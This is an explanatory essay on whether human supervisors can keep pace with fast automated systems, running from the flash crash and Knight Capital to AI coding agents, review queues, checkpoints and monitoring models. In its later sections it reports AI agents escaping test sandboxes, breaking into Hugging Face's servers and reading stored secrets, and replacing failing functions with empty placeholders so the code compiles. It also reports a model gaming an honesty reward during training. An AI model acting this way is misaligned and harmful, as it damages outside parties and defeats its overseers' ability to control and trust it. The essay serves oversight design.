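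### Five milliseconds on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour, in what is known as the flash crash. The two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated it jointly. According to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the main indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes.

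*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) quotes the regulators' account of how the crash began. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a large mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It therefore sold faster whenever others traded more, even when they were only passing the same contracts around.

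High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded the contracts back and forth. The regulators report that in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Kirilenko and colleagues find that these traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days. However, they and the slower intermediaries together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 for sale. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

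The end of the fall was too quick for anyone to follow. According to *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010), the account given by the head of the exchange operator CME Group, the E-mini dropped 12.75 points in about 500 milliseconds, and the last 6 of those points took 5 milliseconds. Stop orders caused that final drop. These are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, so each sale can trigger the next. A person who needed 2.72 seconds to respond would have taken more than 500 times as long as that final drop.

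The exchange's computers stopped the cascade with a function called Stop Logic, which checks whether triggered stop orders would push the price outside a set range (6 points for the E-mini). If so, it pauses trading for five seconds, during which traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, and then restarts the market with an auction. The E-mini reopened 0.75 points higher and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

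Individual shares had no common pause, and their prices kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them, but Donohue believes that orders then went to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Procter & Gamble reached its low nearly two minutes after the futures had begun to recover. Accenture traded at one cent about 40 seconds later. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 prices.

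Donohue credits the pause with helping the recovery, but he was defending his own exchange's mechanism, and a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause. The price of the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 also began to rise at about the same moment, without a pause of its own. Traders constantly exploit differences between its price and the E-mini's, so the pause may have helped both. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a regulatory advisory committee judged that the five-second pause had worked well that day but could be too short if major news broke.

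The market-wide circuit breakers, an older safeguard, did not trigger. They had thresholds at falls of 10%, 20% and 30%, but at that time of day a fall had to reach 20% to trigger them, and the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10%. The breakers measured only the size of a fall, so its speed made no difference.

The five-second pause gave people no time to understand what was happening. It was enough because stopping did not depend on a diagnosis. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund company's program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists preliminary findings from 18 May and final ones from 30 September. Regulators needed almost five months to explain about half an hour of trading, and economists kept disputing parts of the explanation.

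### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how staff at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, tried to diagnose the problem first. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once activated it. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter that tracked this in 2005 and never retested the function.

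When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders nonstop. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. It was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and about $3.15 billion in shares it had sold. Closing these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of delay.

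From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent 97 automatic e-mails that named the faulty function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and the staff generally did not read such messages. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account meant for unmatched trades. But their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from.

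The technicians then guessed wrong and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well. All eight servers stayed connected to the market, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

The account had a limit of $2 million. If the positions grew steadily and all went into this account, they passed that limit in less than a second. An automatic stop linked to the limit could have acted then, whereas the staff took about 3,000 times as long to act. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

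| | Machine | People |
|---|---|---|
| E-mini, 6 May 2010 | The last 6 points of the fall took 5 milliseconds | An automatic pause acted in their place |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Positions passed the account's limit in under a second, by the estimate above | Stopping the orders took about 45 minutes |

Knight's error grew at a steady rate instead of doubling, so the earlier limit of 3.3 doubling times does not apply. The relevant limit was how many minutes of losses the firm could afford. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement and described the case as its first under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. Among other things, the rule calls for automatic limits that block orders before they reach an exchange.

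### How often a supervisor should look

Knight's managers were watching when the trouble began, but most supervisors have other work and look in only from time to time, because each look takes attention. The psychologist John Senders gave an early answer to how often they should look. He used a theorem about signals to show that an observer has to read an instrument at least twice per cycle of its fastest movement to follow it. If a needle's fastest cycle takes ten seconds, the observer has to read it at least every five seconds.

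In 1970, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, analyzed how often a supervisor should check a semi-automatic system. In his model, the supervisor occasionally reads the system's state and resets its controls. Each reading takes effort, but the information becomes less useful as it ages. The best interval between readings balances that effort against the loss of useful information.

A simple case shows the arithmetic. Suppose each check costs C, removes whatever has gone wrong, and is followed by a loss whose hourly rate rises steadily by b every hour. With a check every T hours, the average cost per hour is

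C/T + b·T/2,

which is lowest at T = √(2C/b). If a check costs $20 and the loss rate rises by $10 an hour every hour, the best interval is 2 hours. The second column of the table gives the cost per hour for this case. In the third column, the loss rate starts to rise equally fast, but the error behind it doubles every hour.

| Interval between checks | Steadily rising loss | Loss from an error that doubles every hour |
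|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $42.50 | $43 |
| 1 hour | $25 | $26 |
| 2 hours | $20 | $27 |
| 4 hours | $25 | $69 |
| 8 hours | $42.50 | about $650 |

For the steady loss, checking twice as often as is best is exactly as bad as checking half as often, and neither mistake is serious. For the doubling error, the best interval is about an hour and a half, and checking half as often is much worse than checking twice as often. A supervisor who does not know how errors grow should therefore check too often rather than too rarely.

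The calculation assumes that a check is instantaneous and perfect. At Knight it was neither. People looked at the right account within minutes but could not interpret it. Sheridan's trade-off sets how long a fault may wait before someone looks, and understanding and stopping the fault takes additional time.

### How many machines one person can run

A supervisor can use the time between looks to attend to other machines. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who study how people work with robots, proposed in 2003 to measure this by fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once. It depends on two times. The neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. Fan-out is then roughly

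neglect time / interaction time.

If the neglect time starts only when the interaction ends, the exact fan-out is one more than the ratio of neglect time to interaction time, because the supervisor is also attending to one robot. If each robot works for 9 minutes after each minute of attention, the fan-out is 10. Either doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes or halving the interaction time raises it to 19.

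This assumes that the robots need attention one at a time. In practice, two may get stuck at once, and one has to wait. Queueing theory covers that case. The table uses the same averages of 9 minutes and 1 minute, but both times vary at random, following exponential distributions.

| Robots | Robots working, on average | Supervisor's time taken up | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 48% | 0.5 minutes |
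| 10 | 7.5 | 83% | 2.0 minutes |
| 15 | 8.8 | 98% | 5.3 minutes |

Going from 5 robots to 10 adds about three working robots, while going from 10 to 15 adds just over one and more than doubles each robot's wait. The time to intervene includes this wait, so the average time before a robot that asks for help is working again rises from 1.5 minutes with 5 robots to 6.3 minutes with 15.

The model also leaves out the time a person needs, after switching from one robot to another, to recall what the second one was doing. This recall time lengthens the interaction time and lowers the fan-out, probably more for complicated tasks than for simple ones.

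Fan-out measures output and counts only the robots that stop or ask for help, so it misses a robot that confidently does the wrong thing. With 10 robots, a fault that begins just after the supervisor moves on goes unseen for 11 minutes on average, 9 of neglect and 2 of waiting. If such a fault can do lasting damage within 5 minutes, 10 robots are too many, and the supervisor needs to check even a single robot before it asks for help.

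## How AI execution compares in speed with human supervision

Norbert Wiener described the danger of slow supervision 52 years before Knight Capital's losses. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attributes much of the risk from learning machines to people and machines working on different time scales. A driver may react to a wall only after the car has hit it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

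The car is too fast for its driver. The factory is not especially fast, but its owner gets his information late. Wiener compares people who get information late to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot feel their body's position. Similarly, a person with an off switch cannot use it properly without knowing when to press it.

Wiener also claims that such problems arise whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster. The cascade rule calls for different time scales, but it applies to a different case. Its inner controller holds whatever target it receives, and a bad steam target does little damage in the few minutes before the temperature controller changes it. Wiener had in mind machines that pursue a purpose people may have stated badly, and that can finish before anyone has the data to intervene.

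### Three conditions for supervising an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running code or sending messages. The following three conditions are inferences from results in control theory, which has no theorem about people supervising such agents.

- The supervisor leaves at least about four of the agent's time constants between corrections. The time constant here is the time the agent takes to bring about 63% of its work into line with a new instruction.
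- The time to intervene is shorter than the time to harm.
- The review load is below 1. This is the reviewing time that new work demands, divided by the reviewing time available.

The first condition applies the minimum separation ratio of 4 from cascade control. The second covers a single wrong course of action, just as the limits on growth and delay cover an error that keeps returning. The third is needed because work piles up when it arrives faster than people can review it.

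A faster agent makes the first condition easier to meet and the other two harder. Suppose an agent has a time constant of 15 minutes and its supervisor corrects it once an hour. The supervisor needs 20 minutes to intervene, a wrong course of action causes irreversible damage after two hours, and reviewing the agent's output takes half the time available for review. The table shows what happens if only the agent's speed changes.

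| Agent's speed | Interval between corrections, in time constants | Time to harm | Review load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 4 hours | 0.25 |
| Original | 4 | 2 hours | 0.5 |
| 2 times | 8 | 1 hour | 1 |
| 4 times | 16 | 30 minutes | 2 |
| 10 times | 40 | 12 minutes | 5 |

At half its original speed, the agent is still carrying out the last correction when the next one arrives. At double speed, the backlog of unreviewed work begins to grow. Above six times the original speed, the damage is complete before the supervisor can stop it, even though the separation between the two loops exceeds the minimum in any handbook. A supervisor therefore cannot use the ratio of speeds alone to judge whether the arrangement is safe.

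The table assumes that harm occurs at the pace of the agent's own work. Some harm depends on slower outside events, such as a customer acting on a wrong e-mail, and a faster agent would not speed up that harm as much. The table also assumes that people keep reviewing the same share of the output with the same care.

### The queue in front of the reviewer

Long before the review load reaches 1, work begins to wait. Take one reviewer who handles 15 items an hour, or one every four minutes on average. If items arrive at random and reviews vary in length in the way the simplest queueing model assumes, the mean time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is

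1/(15 − λ) hours,

where λ is the number of items that arrive per hour.

| Items arriving per hour | Review load | Mean time until reviewed | One item in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 10 | 0.67 | 12 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 12 | 0.80 | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| 14 | 0.93 | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 14.5 | 0.97 | 2 hours | 6 hours |

An increase from 10 items an hour to 14 is only 40% more work, but each item takes five times as long to get through review, 60 minutes instead of 12. The reviewer still spends four minutes on it, and it waits for the other 56. At 20 items an hour there is no steady state. The backlog grows by five items an hour and reaches 40 after an eight-hour day, which is 2 hours and 40 minutes of reviewing.

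Agents often deliver work in batches, which lengthens the wait for review even when the hourly total is modest. If ten items arrive together once an hour and one reviewer spends four minutes on each, the reviewer finishes an item after 22 minutes on average and the last one after 40.

The wait for review matters more for safety when the work takes effect before the review. If nothing takes effect until a person approves it, a long queue reduces output. If the agent's changes take effect immediately, or the agent builds further work on them, the wait adds to the time to intervene. In the example with a 20-minute time to intervene, 56 minutes in the queue would raise it to 76 minutes.

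When 14 items arrive an hour, adding a second reviewer who works from the same queue cuts the mean time an item spends waiting and under review from an hour to about 5 minutes. Having the single reviewer spend half as long on each item would cut it to just under 4 minutes without new staff. This works only if the shorter review still finds the faults, but it costs little and can be done without an announcement.

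### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before it is merged. The mean number of merged pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

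The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The load per reviewer therefore doubled, and the way the company reviewed code changed.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
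| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives rough absolute numbers. The number of pull requests with a commented human review grew about 1.7-fold, only a little more than the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals.

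The amount of careful reviewing each person did thus hardly changed, although the work tripled. If the company had kept its old standard of review, the review load would have doubled and exceeded 1, unless reviewers had previously been using less than half of their available time. The company avoided a growing backlog mostly by having people review a smaller share of the code and review much of that share less closely.

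The slowest pull requests with a commented review also took longer to reach a decision. Before the increase, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from the first piece of work to the final decision. That figure peaked near 114 hours in 2025 and was still about 73 hours in 2026, even though far fewer pull requests received a commented review. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the final decision than other changes of similar size by the same developer.

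He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undo an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The lighter review may therefore have been harmless, or its harms may take longer to appear than the study lasted.

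It is less certain how much of the extra output AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it. Estimates of the average effect of adoption range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method, and the effect grows with use. Results from other research that He and colleagues cite range from a 19% slowdown among experienced open-source developers to speedups of 21–56% on isolated tasks. The review figures are counts of what happened, so they do not depend on this estimate. But the company gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and had many new code repositories, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

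### One engineer and 64 agents

At that company, developers still submitted changes one at a time. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, removed most of those human steps in May 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He works at Anthropic, which made the model he used, and his account is the main source for the details.

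At the peak, about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked in parallel and wrote some 1,300 lines a minute. The final change added just over a million lines. To read them all as they appeared, working 12 hours a day, Sumner would have had to read about 7,600 lines an hour. If a careful reviewer can read 400 lines an hour, the review load would have been about 19.

Sumner supervised the process that produced the code and read only part of the code. For each agent that wrote code, two others looked for faults in that code without access to the first agent's reasoning. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that the translation did not involve. Sumner watched the output, compared samples of the old and new code side by side, and checked that the reviewing agents caught real discrepancies. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions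 for all the agents instead of repairing the code by hand.

Two of Sumner's corrections show that the three conditions can apply very differently within one project. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to disrupt one another's unfinished work, because they shared one copy of the code and some ran commands that set aside or discarded other agents' changes. No person could have read the output closely enough to prevent this, but it did little harm because the agents could start again. Later, when Sumner told the agents to get all the parts to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He added a rule for the reviewing agents, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. He could therefore judge the effect of such a correction on the same day, and had time to make many of them in 11 days.

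The time to harm was long throughout, because no released version of Bun contained the new code until after the tests had passed. Sumner could therefore accept a review load that no human reader could have handled. He lists 19 known regressions that the tests missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. No independent count of faults exists. A translation is also unusually easy to supervise this way, because the old program defines the right answer for almost every test.

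### How long agents run and how often people stop them

Most users of coding agents work at a smaller scale and stay at the keyboard. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn takes about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

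The first condition is easy to meet because the agent stops at the end of each turn and waits for the user to reply. The user can then judge a finished result without waiting four time constants. Some users find the agent too slow. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, while in 32% the user supplied missing context or a correction.

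New users let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the data include only the interruptions that took place, so we can't tell from them how many errors users missed.

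The two styles of supervision differ most when an action cannot be undone. Approval comes before the action, but interruption usually comes after the agent has started, which is too late if an e-mail has already gone to a customer. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions through its API are irreversible, based on a sample of nearly a million actions that Claude itself classified. If every action had the same chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 would have a 55% chance of containing at least one that was. Irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, where supervisors would meet them much more often.

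METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a common measure of AI progress called the "time horizon". It is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Anthropic cites a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. As Anthropic points out, the figure measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model runs, so it can mislead people about AI execution times.

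A supervisor who mistook the five hours for running time would greatly overestimate the time available to step in. If the agent finished in 20 minutes, any harm it did during the task would happen within those 20 minutes. The horizon is more relevant to the review load, because a result that would take a person five hours to produce may take much of an hour or longer to check.

### Twelve days at OpenAI

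In Claude Code, a person typically starts the task and reads the answer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents underwent automated tests of their hacking skills, with some safeguards deliberately turned off, and several teams shared the job of watching them. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report gives the dates.

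| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Reached the internet against the rules | An internal team saw instances of this around that time |
| 26 June | Took control of an internal server | |
| 27 June | | Responders followed up an alert and linked it to a test; on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover and shut the server down |
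| 7 July | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | |
| 19 July | | Detected suspicious activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | | Linked it to Hugging Face, informed the company and began containment |
| 21 July | | Disclosed the incident |

The agents began the intrusion three days after internet access was renewed on 8 July. OpenAI began containment 12 days after the renewal, so intervention took four times as long as harm. By then the attack had been over for a week. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

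The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the agents did all this to try to solve the test tasks, because they had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions.

Three days is a long time compared with the flash crash, and people can do a lot in that time. OpenAI's staff acted quickly once they understood what they were seeing, and they shut the server down on 5 July, within a day of the alert. But the information they had was in separate places. One team saw forbidden internet access in late May, 46 days before the intrusion. In June, responders saw that agents were exchanging messages through the server, but in early July the leaders of incident response did not realise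 this or understand why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The same gap continued for four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that day, still unaware of its own part in it, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help in revoking some stolen credentials. OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. This is close to Wiener's ataxia, because OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time but did not know that it needed to.

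Most of the evidence about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the week after the attack. The tests also differed from ordinary use because the models ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

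The delay was longer in another incident that summer, which involved a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The access happened on 18 June and was discovered only in August, at least 44 days later. When discovery takes six weeks, a faster way to stop an agent barely shortens the time to intervene.

### If the agent does not follow its target

One possible objection is that this treats an agent like a steam-flow controller, which moves predictably towards its target. An agent may misread an instruction, follow it for an hour and then do something else, or follow it in a way nobody wanted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

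The objection is right about the first condition. The ratio of 4 comes from a pair of linear first-order loops, and the more general stability theorem requires the fast part to settle where its target puts it. If an agent does not settle there, the theorem does not apply, however much faster the agent is than its supervisor. Sumner's agents responded quickly to the instruction to make everything compile, and waiting longer before the next correction would only have produced more placeholders. The ratio of 4 therefore has no special significance for agents. The advice to let an agent finish responding to one correction before issuing another for the same fault still holds, but only if the agent is responding to the correction at all.

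The second condition applies whether the agent is linear, erratic or deceptive, because damage that is complete before the stop takes effect cannot be prevented by it. The objection still matters, because the agent's behaviour affects the two times and makes them harder to estimate. Agents that communicate through unexpected channels take longer to detect. Agents can also undo a correction that seemed to have worked by finding a new route, as OpenAI's did within three days of the shutdown on 5 July.

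Average times are a poor guide when the times vary widely. Suppose the time to intervene averages 20 minutes, the time to harm averages an hour, and the two follow independent exponential distributions. The harm then comes first in a quarter of cases, even though the average time to harm is three times the average time to intervene. If it were nine times as long, the harm would still come first in one case in ten. Supervisors should therefore compare a slow intervention with a fast harm.

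The third condition also still applies, because a backlog grows whenever work arrives faster than people review it, regardless of what produced it. The waiting times of 12 minutes and an hour are less general, because they depend on how randomly items arrive and how much reviews vary. A load below 1 also doesn't show whether the reviews find faults. The software company that He and colleagues studied could have met the condition with silent approvals alone. An adequate review also takes longer when an agent's mistakes are hard to see.

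Human review can stop harm only if both remaining conditions hold, but it may fail even then. Wiener concluded that where people cannot interfere in time, they had better be sure the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

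## Keeping human supervision effective when execution is faster

People cannot read and decide much faster than they already do, so to keep up with a faster agent, a supervisor needs other ways to shorten the time it takes to intervene, lengthen the time before harm occurs, or reduce the amount of review. Each of the usual measures does at least one of these but has drawbacks.

| Measure | What it changes | What it costs |
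|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Shorter stretches of unreviewed work, and so a shorter time to intervene | The agent stands idle during each review |
| Holding periods | Longer time to harm | Every result arrives later |
| Reversible actions | Longer time to harm | Saved copies, and limits on what the agent may do |
| Automatic stops and monitoring models | Shorter time to intervene, lower review load | Missed faults, false alarms and some delay |
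| Fewer parallel agents | Lower review load | Less output |
| Risk-based sampling | Lower review load | Faults in the unreviewed part stay hidden |

### How far apart to put checkpoints

If the agent works for T minutes between checkpoints and each review takes r minutes, the agent works T/(T + r) of the time. The table uses r = 5 minutes.

| Execution between checkpoints | Share of full output | Reviewing in an 8-hour day |
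|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% | 4 hours |
| 15 minutes | 75% | 2 hours |
| 30 minutes | 86% | 69 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 92% | 37 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 96% | 19 minutes |

Stopping every 5 minutes halves the output. Stopping every 30 minutes keeps 86% of it but leaves up to 30 minutes of work unreviewed. Extending the interval from 30 minutes to 120 adds only 10 percentage points of output and quadruples the amount of work that can go unreviewed.

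The table overstates the share for long intervals, because a longer stretch usually produces more to read. If a review takes four minutes plus one minute for every five minutes of execution, the share is 75% at 30 minutes and never exceeds 83%, however long the interval.

The time to harm sets the upper limit on T. A wrong course that begins just after a checkpoint runs for the whole stretch before anyone looks at it. The reviewer may then arrive w minutes late, needs r minutes to find the fault, and has to wait c minutes for the correction to take effect. If the damage continues to develop while the agent is stopped, the supervisor can prevent it only if

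T + w + r + c < time to harm.

Suppose damage becomes irreversible after 60 minutes, the reviewer always arrives 15 minutes late, the review takes 5 minutes and the correction takes 10. The agent's working interval between reviews, T, must then stay below 30 minutes. Because the agent is idle while it waits for the reviewer and during the review, its output is at most 60% of what it could produce working continuously. A punctual reviewer would allow intervals of up to 45 minutes and output of up to 90%. If damage became irreversible after 30 minutes, no interval would work with the late reviewer.

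Often the damage develops only while the agent keeps acting. In that case, only T has to be shorter than the time to harm, and a late review reduces output but not safety.

Below this limit, the supervisor can choose the interval that wastes the least time. After a wrong turn, the agent has to redo half a stretch of work on average. If wrong turns occur once in every M minutes of execution, the calculation behind Sheridan's trade-off gives a best interval of √(2rM). With five-minute reviews, the best interval is 77 minutes if a wrong turn occurs every ten hours and 35 minutes if one occurs every two hours. If the time to harm allows only 30 minutes, the supervisor has to use a 30-minute interval in both cases.

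Checkpoints also limit how much a faster agent can deliver. Suppose an agent stops for a five-minute review after each piece of work, and each piece takes it an hour. If it becomes ten times faster and still stops after each piece, it delivers only 5.9 times as much, because the reviews still take five minutes. Even an infinitely fast agent would deliver only 13 times as much.

Coding agents usually stop before certain kinds of action, rather than at set times. In Manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user before most file edits, commands and network requests. OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what its commands can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access, can change files only in its working folder and asks before going beyond these limits. It also asks before using an outside tool in a way that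 the tool's maker has labelled destructive. This approach doesn't require an estimate of the time to harm, but someone has to make sure that the list of dangerous actions is complete.

### Giving people longer to catch a mistake

In a holding period, an action waits for a fixed time before it takes effect, and anyone who objects during that time can stop it. Suppose an agent's e-mails to customers are held for two hours before they are sent. A supervisor who checks the outbox every hour and needs ten minutes to read it will have seen every e-mail at least 50 minutes before it goes out. The agent keeps working in the meantime, so it sends as many e-mails as before, but each goes out two hours later. At 15 e-mails an hour, 30 are waiting at any moment.

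If the supervisor does nothing, an agent at a checkpoint stays stopped, whereas an action in a holding period goes ahead when the period ends. Holding periods therefore let actions through unread if the supervisor falls ill or the review load rises above 1. They suit actions that are individually minor, and are of little use when the agent needs a reply before it can continue.

Making an action reversible lengthens the time to harm further, because the damage becomes permanent only when it spreads beyond what people can restore. Programmers get much of this reversibility from version control, which keeps earlier states of files. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model approves actions in the user's place, but edits inside the project folder run without any check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* justifies this by pointing out that people can review those edits later through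 version control. OpenAI's Codex looks for version control when it starts, and recommends a setting that allows edits if it finds it and one that allows only reading if it doesn't. OpenAI also advises users to save versions often, so that undoing a mistake discards little good work.

Anthropic used the same approach on a larger scale in February 2026, while training its model Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed the model writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none, and adding disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. They went back to a copy saved before the model learned these behaviors and changed the training tasks, which set training back three days.

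Some actions can't be fully undone, even if they look reversible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that found a faster way to train a small language model in a public contest. The model was told to post the result only on the company's internal chat, but it also got out of its sandbox and published the result on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and a series of later record entries cite it. People keep what they have learned from a message after it is deleted, so anything that leaves the organisation should first go through a checkpoint or a holding period.

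### A monitor between the agent and the person

An automatic stop can act in milliseconds, as the one that triggered the exchange's five-second pause did in the flash crash, but a fixed rule covers only dangers specified in advance. A monitoring model can also evaluate actions that nobody listed. It acts as a middle loop, reacting within seconds and passing the cases it cannot resolve to a person. Adding layers to a cascade usually slows the outermost loop, but a person is already so much slower than the agent that a middle loop can fit between them.

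Some monitors block each action until they have checked it, so a slow check delays the agent but does not come too late to prevent harm. Other monitors check actions while the agent keeps working, and they must detect a fault and stop the agent before the fault causes harm.

The first kind can greatly reduce the number of questions that reach a person. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that decides whether Codex may take an action outside its sandbox. They illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

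| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review needed | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing agent | 720 |
| Denied by the reviewing agent | 7 |
| Stopped to ask the user | 3 |

In the other four denied cases, Codex found a safer way to continue. A person spending 15 seconds on each of the 720 requests would need three hours. Spending five minutes on each of the remaining three would take only 15 minutes.

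Auto mode works similarly. When the second model blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the check gives no verdict, the action does not run, and the same is true in Codex when a check fails. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now starts in auto mode for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. By default, auto mode blocks production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, among many other things. Users can add rules that require their own approval for particular commands.

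A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but lead to an outcome nobody would approve. After several such incidents during internal use of a long-running model, OpenAI paused access to it and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the session and lets the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI gives no numbers and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay.

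When a model under test tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, Anthropic's new monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. Such reviews can reveal a problem only after the action has happened.

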